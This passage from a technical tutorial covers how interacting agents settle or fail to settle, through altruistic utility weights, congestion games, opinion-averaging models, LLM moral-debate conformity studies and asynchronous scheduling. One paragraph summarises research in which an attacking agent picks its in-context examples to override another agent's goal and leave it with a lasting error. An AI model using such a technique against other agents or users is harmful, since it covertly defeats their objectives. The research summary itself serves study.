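When *ab* is below one, the circularity doesn't affect what either agent chooses. Dividing all of agent 1's values by the positive number 1 − *ab* doesn't change their order, so agent 1 ranks outcomes by *u*₁ + *au*₂, however much agent 2 cares in return. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, likewise note that circular care reduces to a weighted sum under suitable conditions.

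In the two-slot game, an agent is indifferent between the slots when its weight on the other's satisfaction is one. If both weights are one, their product *ab* is also one and the formula fails. When *ab* is below one, at most one agent can prefer the other's slot, so they can't each insist on what suits the other.

In a 1983 dissertation, the economist David Pearce worked out what goes wrong at and above the limit. Suppose both weights are one and each agent gets a payoff of one from its own action. Then *U*₁ = 1 + *U*₂ and *U*₂ = 1 + *U*₁, so each agent's satisfaction must be one higher than the other's, which is impossible. Agents that published satisfaction scores and updated them by these rules would keep raising them forever.

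If both weights are two, the equations have a solution again, but an absurd one:

*U*₁ = −(*u*₁ + 2*u*₂) / 3.

According to the formula, both agents are more satisfied when either has less. Pearce contrasted this with a step-by-step process in which a fall of one in agent 1's payoff lowers its satisfaction by one, then agent 2's by two, then agent 1's by a further four. The losses keep growing, so the agents never approach the formula's solution. In the two-slot game, the formula gives agent 1 a satisfaction of −7/3 for meeting in the morning, −8/3 for meeting in the afternoon and zero for missing the meeting, so software that maximised this number would try to miss the meeting.

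When both weights are two, adding up the echoes one at a time doesn't settle which slot agent 1 prefers. Its running totals for the morning and afternoon are 3 and 2, then 7 and 8, then 19 and 16, then 35 and 40. The slot with the higher total changes at every step, so the agent's choice depends on when it stops adding.

Going over the limit doesn't always cause indecision, though. If agent 1's weight is 0.01 and agent 2's is 1,000, *ab* is ten and the totals grow without bound. But agent 1's running total always favours the morning, and agent 2's does from the second step on.

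The economist Theodore Bergstrom returned to mutual care in 1989 with *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, which includes a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999), he studied when such equations give each person a unique ranking of outcomes. His analysis relies on dominant-diagonal matrices, which here means that an agent's own term outweighs its combined weights on the others. This holds, for example, if each agent's weights on the others add up to less than one.

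A weight that works for two agents may therefore be too high for a larger group. If every agent gives the same weight to every other, a weight of 0.2 works for up to five agents and fails at six, where each agent's weights on the others add up to one. In groups of three or more, the other agents' weights can also change an agent's choices. For example, if agent 1 cares about agent 2, and agent 2 cares about agent 3, then agent 1 indirectly cares about agent 3.

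A designer can avoid all this by having each agent weigh the others' own payoffs rather than their satisfaction. The calculation is then not circular whatever the weights, although the weights may still be unwise for other reasons.

### When every equilibrium is efficient

An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other joint action would give some agent more without giving another less. Equilibria often aren't Pareto optimal, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But in *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) proved that every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal in a class of games where agents care about one another's satisfaction.

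The theorem's main premise is that an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on the others' payoffs. An agent may care how well the others are doing, but their actions can't affect its payoff in any other way. Its payoff must also be *continuous* in theirs, so that a tiny change in their payoffs can't make its payoff jump.

The last premise is *coherence*, which has two parts. First, for each joint action, exactly one set of payoffs must satisfy all the equations at once, which rules out Pearce's example with weights of one. Second, if we put very large payoffs into the equations, smaller ones must come out, which rules out the example with weights of two. With three or more agents, both parts must still hold when we fix the payoffs of some agents and solve for the rest.

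Suppose two agents each write a report for a different client, and each gives weight 1/2 to the other's satisfaction. Each agent's work directly affects only its own client, so the work that is best for that client is also best for both agents.

More surprisingly, the theorem also covers hostile agents. With weights of −1/2, each agent would like the other to do badly, but they can't both gain by doing worse work. Each would gain only if the other's loss were more than twice its own, which can't be true for both.

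With weights of −2, coherence and the conclusion both fail. In an example that Bergstrom constructed for Ray and Vohra, Hatfield and McCoy hate each other and like whiskey, up to one unit each. Each man's utility works out to two thirds of what the other drinks minus one third of what he drinks himself. In equilibrium neither drinks and both get zero, although each would get one third if both drank a full unit.

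The proof is easiest to follow for agents that wish each other well. Suppose they are at an equilibrium, but another joint action would give all of them more. We put the equilibrium payoffs into the equations for that better joint action. No agent's result can exceed its equilibrium payoff, or the agent would have gained by switching alone. So these equations have a solution at or below the equilibrium payoffs. But the higher payoffs of the better joint action also solve them, and coherence allows only one solution, so no such joint action exists.

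The prisoner's dilemma falls outside the theorem because each prisoner's payoff depends on what the other does, not on how satisfied the other is. Ray and Vohra show that the game can still be forced into the required form, for example with three points each for mutual cooperation, two each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, four for the defector and one for the cooperator. The rule for a cooperator would then be "get three if the other gets three, and one if the other gets four". But any rules that fit these payoffs violate either coherence or continuity. Continuous rules are incoherent because they allow a second set of payoffs for mutual cooperation. Ray and Vohra found a coherent version, but in it a defector's payoff falls to zero as the other's rises to three, then jumps back up to three.

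The theorem also doesn't cover the two-slot game. We can write each agent's payoff in terms of the other's. If agent 1 books the morning, it gets three when agent 2 gets two and zero when agent 2 gets zero. If agent 2 books the morning, it gets two when agent 1 gets three and zero when agent 1 gets zero. When both book the morning, payoffs of three and two fit these rules, but so do two zeros. In general, agents that share slots, queues or machines affect one another through their actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them even if they care about one another's satisfaction. Ray and Vohra don't claim that the games the theorem covers are common.

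Even for those games, the theorem doesn't show that agents reach an equilibrium. Ray and Vohra prove that a pure equilibrium exists under further conditions. But an agent's best action may change as the others' payoffs change, and neither result describes how the agents adjust. The result is strongest for agents that wish each other well, because every equilibrium then gives the same payoffs and no other outcome gives any agent more. These agents therefore have no reason to disagree about which equilibrium to choose.

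### One altruist among three egoists

Resources with queues are a harder case, because each agent's choice changes the others' delays. Selfish agents in a congestion game are guaranteed to settle if they switch one at a time to options that reduce their own delays. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) shows that replacing one selfish agent with an altruist can remove this guarantee.

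In their example, four agents choose between two identical queues. An agent waits 4 minutes if it is alone in its queue, 8 if the queue has two agents, 9 if it has three and 11 if it has four. Three of the agents are egoists, which minimise their own delay. The fourth is an altruist, which minimises the total delay of all four agents, giving its own delay the same weight as each of the others'.

| | Queue 1 | Queue 2 | Total | Next move |
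|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Altruist and 1 egoist, 8 min each | 2 egoists, 8 min each | 32 | The altruist switches, cutting the total to 31 |
| After one move | 1 egoist, 4 min | Altruist and 2 egoists, 9 min each | 31 | An egoist leaves queue 2, cutting its own delay from 9 to 8 |
| After two moves | 2 egoists, 8 min each | Altruist and 1 egoist, 8 min each | 32 | The altruist switches again |

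The last row is the same as the first with the queues swapped, so the agents can cycle forever. The other arrangements are unstable too. If the altruist is alone in one queue, an egoist cuts its delay from 9 to 8 by joining it. If all four agents are in one queue, any egoist can cut its delay from 11 to 4 by leaving. The game therefore has no stable joint action, so changing the order of moves can't make the agents settle.

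The agents keep switching queues because delay rises unevenly. The second user of a queue adds 12 minutes to the total delay, while the third adds only 11, so the altruist would rather be third in a busy queue than second in a quieter one. The egoists prefer the quieter queue, and each time they move, they recreate the situation the altruist wants to leave.

Four selfish agents would settle with two in each queue, and four altruists with three in one and one in the other. Hoefer and Skopalik show that agents settle if they all have the same degree of altruism β, meaning that each minimises (1 − β) times its own delay plus β times the total delay. The potential is (1 − β) times the potential for selfish agents plus β times the total delay. In this example, it is 24 + 8β for the even split and 25 + 6β for the uneven one, so the agents settle on the even split if β is below one half and the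 uneven split if it is above.

Agents with different degrees of altruism are also guaranteed to settle if every delay is linear, meaning that it rises by the same amount with each extra user. Hoefer and Skopalik found a potential that falls with every improving move, whatever the mix of agents, although the number of moves can be exponential. If each agent picks one queue, a stable joint action exists as long as each extra user adds at least as much delay as the one before. With quadratic delays, which meet this condition, agents that choose paths through a network can still have no stable joint action. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

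The guarantee for linear delays assumes that each altruist cares equally about all the others. Bilò (*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, 2013) let each agent give a different weight to every other agent. A stable joint action always exists if the agents in each pair give each other the same weight and no agent gives another more weight than itself. If either condition fails, a stable joint action may not exist, as Bilò showed with three-agent examples. An agent that favours another that doesn't favour it back can therefore prevent the group from settling, even with linear delays.

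When the agents do settle, caring more about one another can make the worst equilibrium worse. With linear delays and selfish agents, the total delay at an equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the minimum. If all agents weigh one another's delays equally with their own, this limit rises to 3, although at least one equilibrium then has the minimum total delay. Bilò shows that if agents care only about the others' delays and ignore their own, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

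Chen and colleagues attribute the higher limit to the number of agents that a single move can affect. A selfish agent moves whenever it gains, but an altruist may stay because its move would hurt others, even if that move is a necessary step towards a better outcome. But when each agent chooses one queue from the same set and delays are linear, the limit falls from 4/3 for selfish agents to 1 for full altruists.

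An example adapted from Hoefer and Skopalik shows how three full altruists can get stuck. Queues A and B take eight minutes per job, and queue C takes four. Agent 1 can use A or B, and agents 2 and 3 can each use B or C. If agent 1 is in B and the others share C, each waits eight minutes, for a total of 24. The best arrangement has one agent in each queue, for a total of 20, but reaching it takes two moves. Agent 1 has no reason to move to A first, because the total would stay at 24. If agent 2 or 3 moved to B first, the total would rise to 36.

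## Estimating how far each agent moves towards the others

An observer usually can't see how much weight each agent gives to the others' payoffs, but a transcript shows what each agent said it preferred before and after it heard from the others. An agent that defers moves towards the others' preferences, and the size of its moves helps predict whether the group will agree, overshoot or stay apart. Movement alone doesn't prove deference, because a good argument can also move an agent that gives no weight to the others' payoffs.

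### Averaging

Suppose the two scheduling agents have agreed on a slot and must now decide how long the meeting will last. Agent 1 first proposes 20 minutes and agent 2 proposes 60. In each round, both agents see the other's last proposal and announce a new one, which is a weighted average of their own last proposal and the other's. An agent's *self-weight*, *s*, is the weight it gives its own last proposal, and it gives the remaining 1 − *s* to the other agent's.

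The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) proposed this kind of rule in *Reaching a Consensus*, as a way for experts to merge their probability estimates. In a group of any size, each agent gives every member a weight of zero or more, including itself, and the weights add up to one. For two agents with the same self-weight, the rules are:

next *x*₁ = *sx*₁ + (1 − *s*)*x*₂

next *x*₂ = *sx*₂ + (1 − *s*)*x*₁

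Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between the agents one round later:

next gap = (2*s* − 1) × (current gap).

Adding the two rules shows that the sum of the positions never changes, so if the gap closes, the agents meet at the midpoint of 40 minutes.

| Self-weight | Gap multiplier | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 60, 20 | 20, 60 | 60, 20 |
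| 0.25 | −0.5 | 50, 30 | 35, 45 | 42.5, 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 30, 50 | 35, 45 | 37.5, 42.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 20, 60 | 20, 60 | 20, 60 |

With a self-weight of zero, each agent copies the other's position, so the two swap places forever. At 0.25 they still swap sides every round, but the gap between them halves each time. At 0.5 they agree after one round, and at 1 neither ever moves. The gap closes as fast at 0.75 as at 0.25. Once the self-weight is below 0.5, lowering it further for both agents delays agreement because they overshoot each other by more.

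A group that is converging slowly can also look deadlocked. With a self-weight of 0.9, the gap is still 16 minutes after four rounds and falls below one minute only after 17.

If the agents have different self-weights, the gap multiplier is *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1, and the final position is closer to where the agent with the higher self-weight started. For example, if agent 1 has a self-weight of 0.9 and agent 2 has 0.6, the gap halves each round and they settle on 28 minutes. Agent 2 moves four times as far as agent 1 in every round, so it ends up four times as far from its opening position as agent 1 does from its own.

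*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives the conditions under which larger groups settle. If every agent has a positive self-weight, however small, the positions always converge. They converge to a single position from any starting positions if and only if at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through a chain. Two agents that hold different positions and never move therefore prevent consensus. An agent that gives equal weight to itself and to each of them ends up halfway between them.

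If agents give no weight to their own positions, it matters more which agents respond to which. When three agents in a ring each copy the next one, their opening positions circulate forever. But if each agent takes the average of the other two positions, they settle, because the difference between any two agents halves and changes sign every round.

An average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so agents that follow DeGroot's rule never move outside the range of the group's opening positions.

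### Staying tied to the first position

Averaging predicts agreement in almost any connected group, but real groups often go on disagreeing. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) explains this by assuming that whatever formed a person's first opinion continues to influence their opinion in every later round. An AI agent may be in a similar position if its user's instructions stay in its prompt throughout the exchange.

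In a common form of their model, each agent first averages as before and then moves part of the way back to its opening position. If λ is the weight on the average and *u*₁ is agent 1's opening position, its rule is:

next *x*₁ = λ[*sx*₁ + (1 − *s*)*x*₂] + (1 − λ)*u*₁.

Agent 2 follows the same rule with its own opening position. Subtracting gives:

next gap = λ(2*s* − 1) × (current gap) + (1 − λ) × (opening gap).

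The last term is the same every round, so the gap can't close and stay closed unless λ is one or the agents opened with the same number. The group rests where the gap reproduces itself:

resting gap = (opening gap) × (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(2*s* − 1)).

With λ = 0.8 and a self-weight of one half, the agents settle on different numbers, 36 and 44, leaving a resting gap of 8 minutes. Further rounds change nothing, because each agent's pull towards the other balances the pull back to its opening position.

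The tie to the opening position also prevents endless swapping. If λ is below one, λ(2*s* − 1) lies strictly between −1 and 1, so any swings die out. Two agents with a self-weight of zero and λ = 0.8 overshoot at first but settle on positions of about 38 and 42 minutes.

As Proskurnikov and Tempo describe, the rule with zero self-weight is also the best response of an agent that minimises λ times its squared distance from the other agent plus 1 − λ times its squared distance from its own opening position. The resting point is then a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't minimise the sum of this quantity over both agents. In this example the gap at equilibrium is 4.4 minutes, while a gap of 2.4 minutes would minimise the sum. Each agent stays too far away because it ignores what the other would gain if it came closer.

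Friedkin and Johnsen showed that each settled opinion is a weighted average of the opening ones, and that DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which agents have no tie to their own opening opinions. They argued that the same process can produce either conformity or lasting conflict, so sociologists didn't need a separate theory for each. After enough rounds, slow averaging looks different in a transcript from a tie to opening positions, because the gap between agents keeps shrinking by the same proportion under slow averaging but levels off above zero when they are tied.

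### A thousand moral dilemmas

Language models often debate verdicts rather than numbers, so they move towards one another by changing their verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The study used posts on which human commenters disagreed most. A model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information, and it had to explain its choice. Models were allowed to change their verdicts but instructed not to adopt an incorrect one just to reach consensus.

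The debates had two formats. In *synchronous* debate, the models answered at the same time, then saw each other's verdicts and explanations and answered again. In *round-robin* debate, they answered in turn, so a later speaker saw the verdicts already given in that round. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen use *inertia* to mean resistance to revising an earlier verdict, and *conformity* to mean responsiveness to verdicts that other agents have already given. The table gives the results for synchronous debates between two models. The revision rate is the share of dilemmas in which a model changed its first-round verdict.

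| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Revision rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 opened in disagreement with Gemini on 464 dilemmas and changed its verdict in only six. If agents average their positions and one hardly moves, the group should end up near that agent's opening position. The final verdicts in GPT's debates did largely follow the pattern of its first-round verdicts, about 80% of which blamed only the other party.

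A high revision rate didn't guarantee agreement. In further debates against the same three models, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest revision rate, at 45%, but failed to agree in 28–31% of debates, compared with 8–15% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B model had often changed its verdict in the failed debates too.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried a prompt that made consensus as important as correctness. All three main models revised their verdicts more often. The share of debates that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% between GPT and Gemini, but rose slightly between Claude and Gemini, from 11.5% to 12.9%. This is roughly what averaging would predict, since more movement from an agent that rarely revises helps close the gap, while two agents that already move a lot may start to overshoot. But the rise is small, each experiment ran only once, and the models could also have switched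 to different new verdicts, since five were available.

GPT behaved very differently in round-robin debate. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 40% when GPT spoke first. Gemini also tended to follow whichever model spoke before it. GPT was therefore hard to persuade once it had given a verdict, but easily adopted one it saw before giving its own.

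When all three models debated in a round-robin, almost every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected the verdict. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of debates ended in a verdict that blamed only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Inertia and conformity in one equation

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an equation that gives each possible verdict a score, which is the sum of:

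- the model's general preference for that verdict;
- how strongly the dilemma itself favours it;
- an inertia term, if the model gave that verdict in the last round;
- a conformity term for each time it appeared in earlier rounds;
- another conformity term for each time it has already appeared in the current round.

The probability of a verdict is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so each term in the score multiplies the odds of that verdict by a fixed factor. Inertia corresponds to self-weight, and conformity to the weight on the other agents. The two preference terms act somewhat like the tie in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, because they keep pulling the agent towards certain verdicts whatever the others choose. The table shows the fitted factors.

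| Model | Its own last verdict | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each appearance in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose that only two verdicts are possible and the preference terms favour neither. We also ignore earlier rounds, whose effect is small. If GPT and its partner disagree and answer again at the same time, the odds that GPT keeps its verdict are 8.31 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the partner speaks first and repeats its own verdict, the odds fall to 8.31 to 9.20, a probability of 47%. The probability that Claude keeps its verdict is about 81% in both cases, while Gemini's falls from 73% to 35%. In the first round, when GPT has no earlier verdict to repeat, it adopts its partner's with a probability of 90%.

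A single self-weight would not capture this difference between formats. Models with high inertia also differ from one another. DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly more inert than GPT, but seeing a verdict earlier in the round roughly halved its odds of giving the same verdict. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and ran without extended reasoning, so newer models need new estimates.

### Moving outside the opening range

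DeGroot's rule and Friedkin and Johnsen's rule both keep every agent within the range of the opening positions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found language models that moved outside this range. They arranged three copies of a model in a ring and asked each copy to rank possible diseases for a set of symptoms and give each disease a probability. Over five further rounds, each copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, including the explanations. They ran ten cases three times each with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

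In one Llama run, the probability of the correct disease, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any copy's opening probability. In 77% of Llama runs, 23% of Qwen runs and 27% of gpt-oss runs, at least one copy went more than 0.10 above the highest opening probability.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden *anchor*, a position that keeps pulling an agent whatever its neighbour does:

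move = *p* × (neighbour's position − own position) + *q* × (anchor − own position).

The self-weight here is 1 − *p* − *q*. If the anchor is the opening position, the equation is a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model. If the anchor lies elsewhere, it can pull the agent out of the opening range. The average strength of the pull, *q*, was about 0.35 for all three models. But Llama's estimated anchors mostly lay well outside the opening range, while the other two models' were usually close to it.

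Extra unknowns always make an equation fit the data used to estimate them better, so Pokharel and Dantu also tested how well the equation with a hidden anchor predicted runs they had left out of the fit. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in the moves, compared with about 5% for either of the older equations. For Qwen it did no better on average than the older equations, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The evidence for a hidden anchor therefore comes almost entirely from Llama.

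Random variation could also explain some of the escapes. Each run has three opening probabilities and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen varied independently at random around the same level, the highest would come from a later round five times out of six. At a margin of 0.02, all three models escaped in about 75% of runs, which chance alone could produce. The Llama result is harder to attribute to chance because its margin is larger.

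Even if the copies' probabilities really did move outside their starting range, a fixed anchor needn't be the cause. The copies exchanged explanations as well as probabilities, and two agents that each think a diagnosis is 60% likely can reasonably become more confident if they have different reasons for it. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from the answers and didn't find it inside the model.

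### Two agents pulling one draft towards different goals

Agents that take turns editing the same draft don't have separate positions to average. In *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025) analysed this case with two very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the networks to use examples in the prompt to improve an estimate in small steps. They then gave each network examples that implied a different goal and had them take turns, each starting from the other's latest output.

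With a single number, the process is easy to follow. Suppose agent 1 wants a 20-minute meeting and agent 2 a 60-minute one. Agent 1 moves the draft a fraction *a* of the way to 20, agent 2 moves the result a fraction *b* of the way to 60, and so on. If both fractions are small, the draft rests close to:

(20*a* + 60*b*) / (*a* + *b*).

With equal fractions, the value settles near 40, and each agent misses its goal by about 20 minutes. If agent 1's fraction is three times agent 2's, the value settles near 30, so agent 1 misses by about 10 minutes and agent 2 by about 30. In general, each agent's error is proportional to the distance between the goals. The transformers worked on many numbers at once, and their examples determined how strongly each transformer moved those numbers in each direction, but neither transformer reached its target.

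When agents take large steps, the shared draft keeps alternating between values. If each agent moves it halfway to its own goal, the draft eventually stands at 33.3 minutes after every turn by agent 1 and at 46.7 minutes after every turn by agent 2.

One agent can also reach its goal while keeping the other from reaching its own. In the single-number case, agent 2 does this by moving the draft all the way to 60 on every turn, which undoes agent 1's change. Cosentino and colleagues worked out how an agent that knows the other's goal and examples can choose its own examples to do this. In tests with the small transformers and GPT-5-mini, the attacking agent came very close to its goal and left the other with a lasting error.

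The analysis assumes that goals stay fixed. If they conflict, more rounds of editing don't remove the conflict, but changing one of the goals can. When Cosentino and colleagues let one agent change its target each turn to help a second agent, the second agent reached its goal faster than it would have alone.

### Reading self-weight from a transcript

For two agents that state numbers, the simplest estimate divides how far an agent moved by how far away the other was. If agent 1 is at 20, sees 60 and moves to 30, it has covered 10 of the 40 minutes, so its self-weight is 0.75. With several rounds of data, the least-squares estimate is:

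1 − *s* = sum of (move × gap) / sum of (gap²),

where the gap is the other agent's position minus the agent's own.

The estimate is useful only if the share stays roughly constant. In the following invented transcript, it doesn't.

| Own position | Other's position | Move | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | +10 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 50 | +2 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 45 | −0.5 | −0.04 |

The agent covers less of the gap each time and finally moves away from the other agent, which averaging can't explain. The anchor equation fits all three moves exactly, with *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2 and an anchor of 10 minutes. The agent's self-weight is therefore 0.5, although the estimate from its first move was 0.75.

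Three observations will almost always fit an equation with three unknowns, so reliable estimates need many more. Pokharel and Dantu combined data from several agents, rounds and runs, and still found that five rounds of one run were often too few. For individual agents, the range of plausible values for the anchor's pull included zero in 46% of cases for Llama and 87% for gpt-oss. The anchor's position is especially uncertain when its pull is weak, because the calculation divides by *q*.

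For verdicts or meeting slots, the analyst can count how often an agent keeps its choice after seeing a different one, or fit an equation like Sachdeva and van Nuenen's. Both methods include some changes that would have happened without the other agent. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model about the same dilemmas alone, GPT's answers matched its opening verdicts from the debates about 86% of the time, Claude's 71–78% and Gemini's 53–54%. The solo prompt differed from the debate prompt, which probably explains part of the mismatch, especially for Gemini.

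Random variation can look like deference. An agent that happens to state an unusually low number will probably state a higher one next time, and if the other agent's number is higher, the first agent will seem to have deferred to it. To help separate the two, the analyst can ask the agent again, showing it its own last answer but not the other agent's message, and compare how far it moves with and without that message.

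The estimate also can't distinguish an agent that yields to everyone from one that heard a convincing argument. To tell them apart, the analyst can keep the other agent's position the same and vary the reasons given for it. If only good reasons move the agent, its self-weight will be lower when the argument is better.

The wording of the prompt can change how readily agents agree. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in three-model debates how they regarded, trusted or influenced one another. On opinion questions where the models initially disagreed, fully positive relations led to more consensus than fully negative ones, both in a team of small OpenAI models and in a team of open-weight models. Telling agents their relations were neutral also gave different results from not mentioning relations. An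 estimate of self-weight therefore applies to a model in a particular setup, and the analyst should repeat it after changing the prompt, the speaking order or the other agents.

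## Deciding who moves when

The two agents that copy each other's bookings settle if they take turns but not if they update at the same time. Real software agents often do neither, because each acts when a message reaches it and messages take time to arrive.

### Late messages and simultaneous moves

Suppose agent 1 has booked the morning and agent 2 the afternoon, and each has just sent the other its booking. When an agent reads a message, it switches to the booking in it and tells the other agent about the change. The agents take turns, but each message arrives late.

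| Event | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Unread by agent 1 | Unread by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | morning | afternoon | "afternoon" | "morning" |
| Agent 1 reads "afternoon" | afternoon | afternoon | | "morning", "afternoon" |
| Agent 2 reads "morning" | afternoon | morning | "morning" | "afternoon" |
| Agent 1 reads "morning" | morning | morning | | "afternoon", "morning" |
| Agent 2 reads "afternoon" | morning | afternoon | "afternoon" | "morning" |

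The last row is the same as the first, so the agents can repeat this cycle forever, even though they never move at the same moment. Each move by agent 1 produces a match, but agent 2 then acts on an old message and breaks it. Taking turns works only if each agent knows about the last move before it makes its own. A designer can ensure this by making agents wait for the latest booking to arrive, which slows every move.

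With three or more agents, the schedule also matters when they choose numbers such as prices or quantities. In the earlier production game, two selfish firms settled under either schedule. If a third firm joins, each firm's best response is half of 15 minus the other two firms' total output. The resting point is 3.75 units each. If all three start at 5 and act together, they cut to 2.5, return to 5 and keep alternating. If they take turns, the first firm moves to 2.5, the second to 3.75, the third to about 4.4 and the first to about 3.4, and they eventually settle at 3.75.

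### Why two resting points allow endless switching

The result of Jaggard and colleagues about best-responding agents is one case of a broader theorem. It covers groups in which each agent has finitely many actions and a response rule with two properties:

- *Bounded recall*: the rule depends only on a fixed number of the most recent joint actions, and possibly on the time.
- *Self-independence*: the rule ignores the agent's own past and present actions.

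If such a group has two or more joint actions it can settle on, there is a *fair* schedule under which, from some starting history, it never settles. A fair schedule never permanently stops any agent from acting, but it can let any combination of agents act at each step. The theorem assumes that every agent sees every action immediately, so the group can fail to settle even when no messages are late.

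The proof involves finding situations in which the outcome is still open. A situation is *committed* if every fair schedule from there leads to the same resting point, and *uncommitted* otherwise. In the two-slot game with copying, both matches are committed and both mismatches are uncommitted. From a mismatch, moving one agent produces a match, but moving both produces the other mismatch. If both agents always move at the same time, the outcome therefore stays open forever.

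For larger groups, the key step compares two committed situations that differ only in one agent's current action. If that agent acts first, it makes the same choice in both, because it ignores its own current action. The situations are identical from then on, so they lead to the same resting point.

Changing one agent's action at a time can turn any joint action into any other. If every starting joint action were committed, they would all therefore lead to the same resting point, which contradicts the assumption that there are at least two resting points. So at least one starting joint action is uncommitted. A longer argument of the same kind shows that a schedule can always give any chosen agent another turn and still leave the outcome open. Repeating this for every agent gives a fair schedule that never commits the group. If the group does come to rest, it isn't committed to staying there,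 so a different schedule can dislodge it, and this can happen repeatedly.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson used this style of proof in 1985 to show that machines can't guarantee agreement if even one might fail. Jaggard and colleagues' theorem assumes that no agent fails, but the agents may still never settle on a joint action because of the limits on their rules. Without those limits, one agent could collect everyone's preferences, choose a joint action and tell the others.

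### Rules and schedules that escape the theorem

Both conditions on the rules are necessary. An agent that always keeps its current action violates self-independence. A group of such agents settles at once, even though every joint action is a resting point. An agent with a positive self-weight also falls outside the theorem, because its next position depends partly on its previous one.

Long memory can also help agents settle. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1, while agent 1 books the afternoon if agent 2 has ever switched from morning to afternoon, and the morning otherwise. The agents can settle on either slot, and they do settle under every fair schedule. Agent 1 only needs to remember whether agent 2 has ever made that switch, but it must remember this permanently.

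Limiting how long agents can go without acting sometimes prevents endless switching. In an example adapted from Jaggard and colleagues, each of five agents turns its alarm on if any other alarm is on, and off otherwise. The group is stable when all alarms are on or all are off. But if only agent 1's alarm is on and agents 1 and 2 act together, agent 1's alarm turns off and agent 2's turns on. If agents 2 and 3 act next, then 3 and 4, and so on around the group, the alarms keep switching forever with only one on at a time. In this schedule, every agent acts at least once in any four consecutive steps. If every agent had to act at least once in any three, the group would always settle. For other groups, the shortest limit that allows endless switching grows exponentially with the number of agents, so trials with shorter limits would never detect it.

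Rules that minimise regret are a partial exception. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always replacing one of its actions with another. Two agents that swap slots forever earn nothing. If agent 1 had booked the morning every time, it would have matched agent 2 half the time and averaged 1.5 points. A *no-regret* rule uses the whole history of play to drive average regret towards zero, so an agent that follows one can't swap like this forever.

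Jaggard and colleagues observed that no-regret rules keep their guarantees when agents act at irregular times, provided no agent goes longer than a fixed limit without acting. The long-run frequencies of joint actions then approach a *correlated equilibrium*, a way of drawing joint actions at random such that no agent gains by departing from its part of the draw, like the shared coin toss in the two-slot game. But only the frequencies converge, so in the chasing game, where no joint action is stable, such agents would keep changing slots.

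The theorem shows that a bad schedule exists, but that schedule may be unlikely. Suppose each of the two copying agents independently acts with probability one half at each step. Whenever they are mismatched, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them acts, which makes them match. The chance that they are still mismatched after ten steps is about one in a thousand. But a program that collects all the agents' answers and sends them out together, as in synchronous debate, produces the bad schedule every time.

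### Two networks that disagree

The internet is a large working example of agents responding to one another's announcements. Its thousands of separately managed networks, such as those of internet providers and universities, find routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network sends its neighbours the route it is using to a destination. A neighbour ranks the routes it receives by its own policy, picks the best and announces any change. It rejects routes that already pass through itself, because traffic on them would loop.

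*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) reduces this process to a simple problem. Each network ranks its permitted routes to one destination. A set of routes is stable if every network has the highest-ranked route that its neighbours' current routes make available.

Their smallest example with more than one stable outcome is called DISAGREE. Networks 1 and 2 both have a direct link to destination 0, but each prefers to go through the other. Network 1 ranks route 120, which goes through network 2, above its direct route 10, and network 2 ranks 210 above 20. Suppose both start on their direct routes and always act at the same time.

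| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 |
| Both see a direct route at the neighbour and switch to it | 120 | 210 |
| Both see that the neighbour's route now passes through them, and switch back | 10 | 20 |
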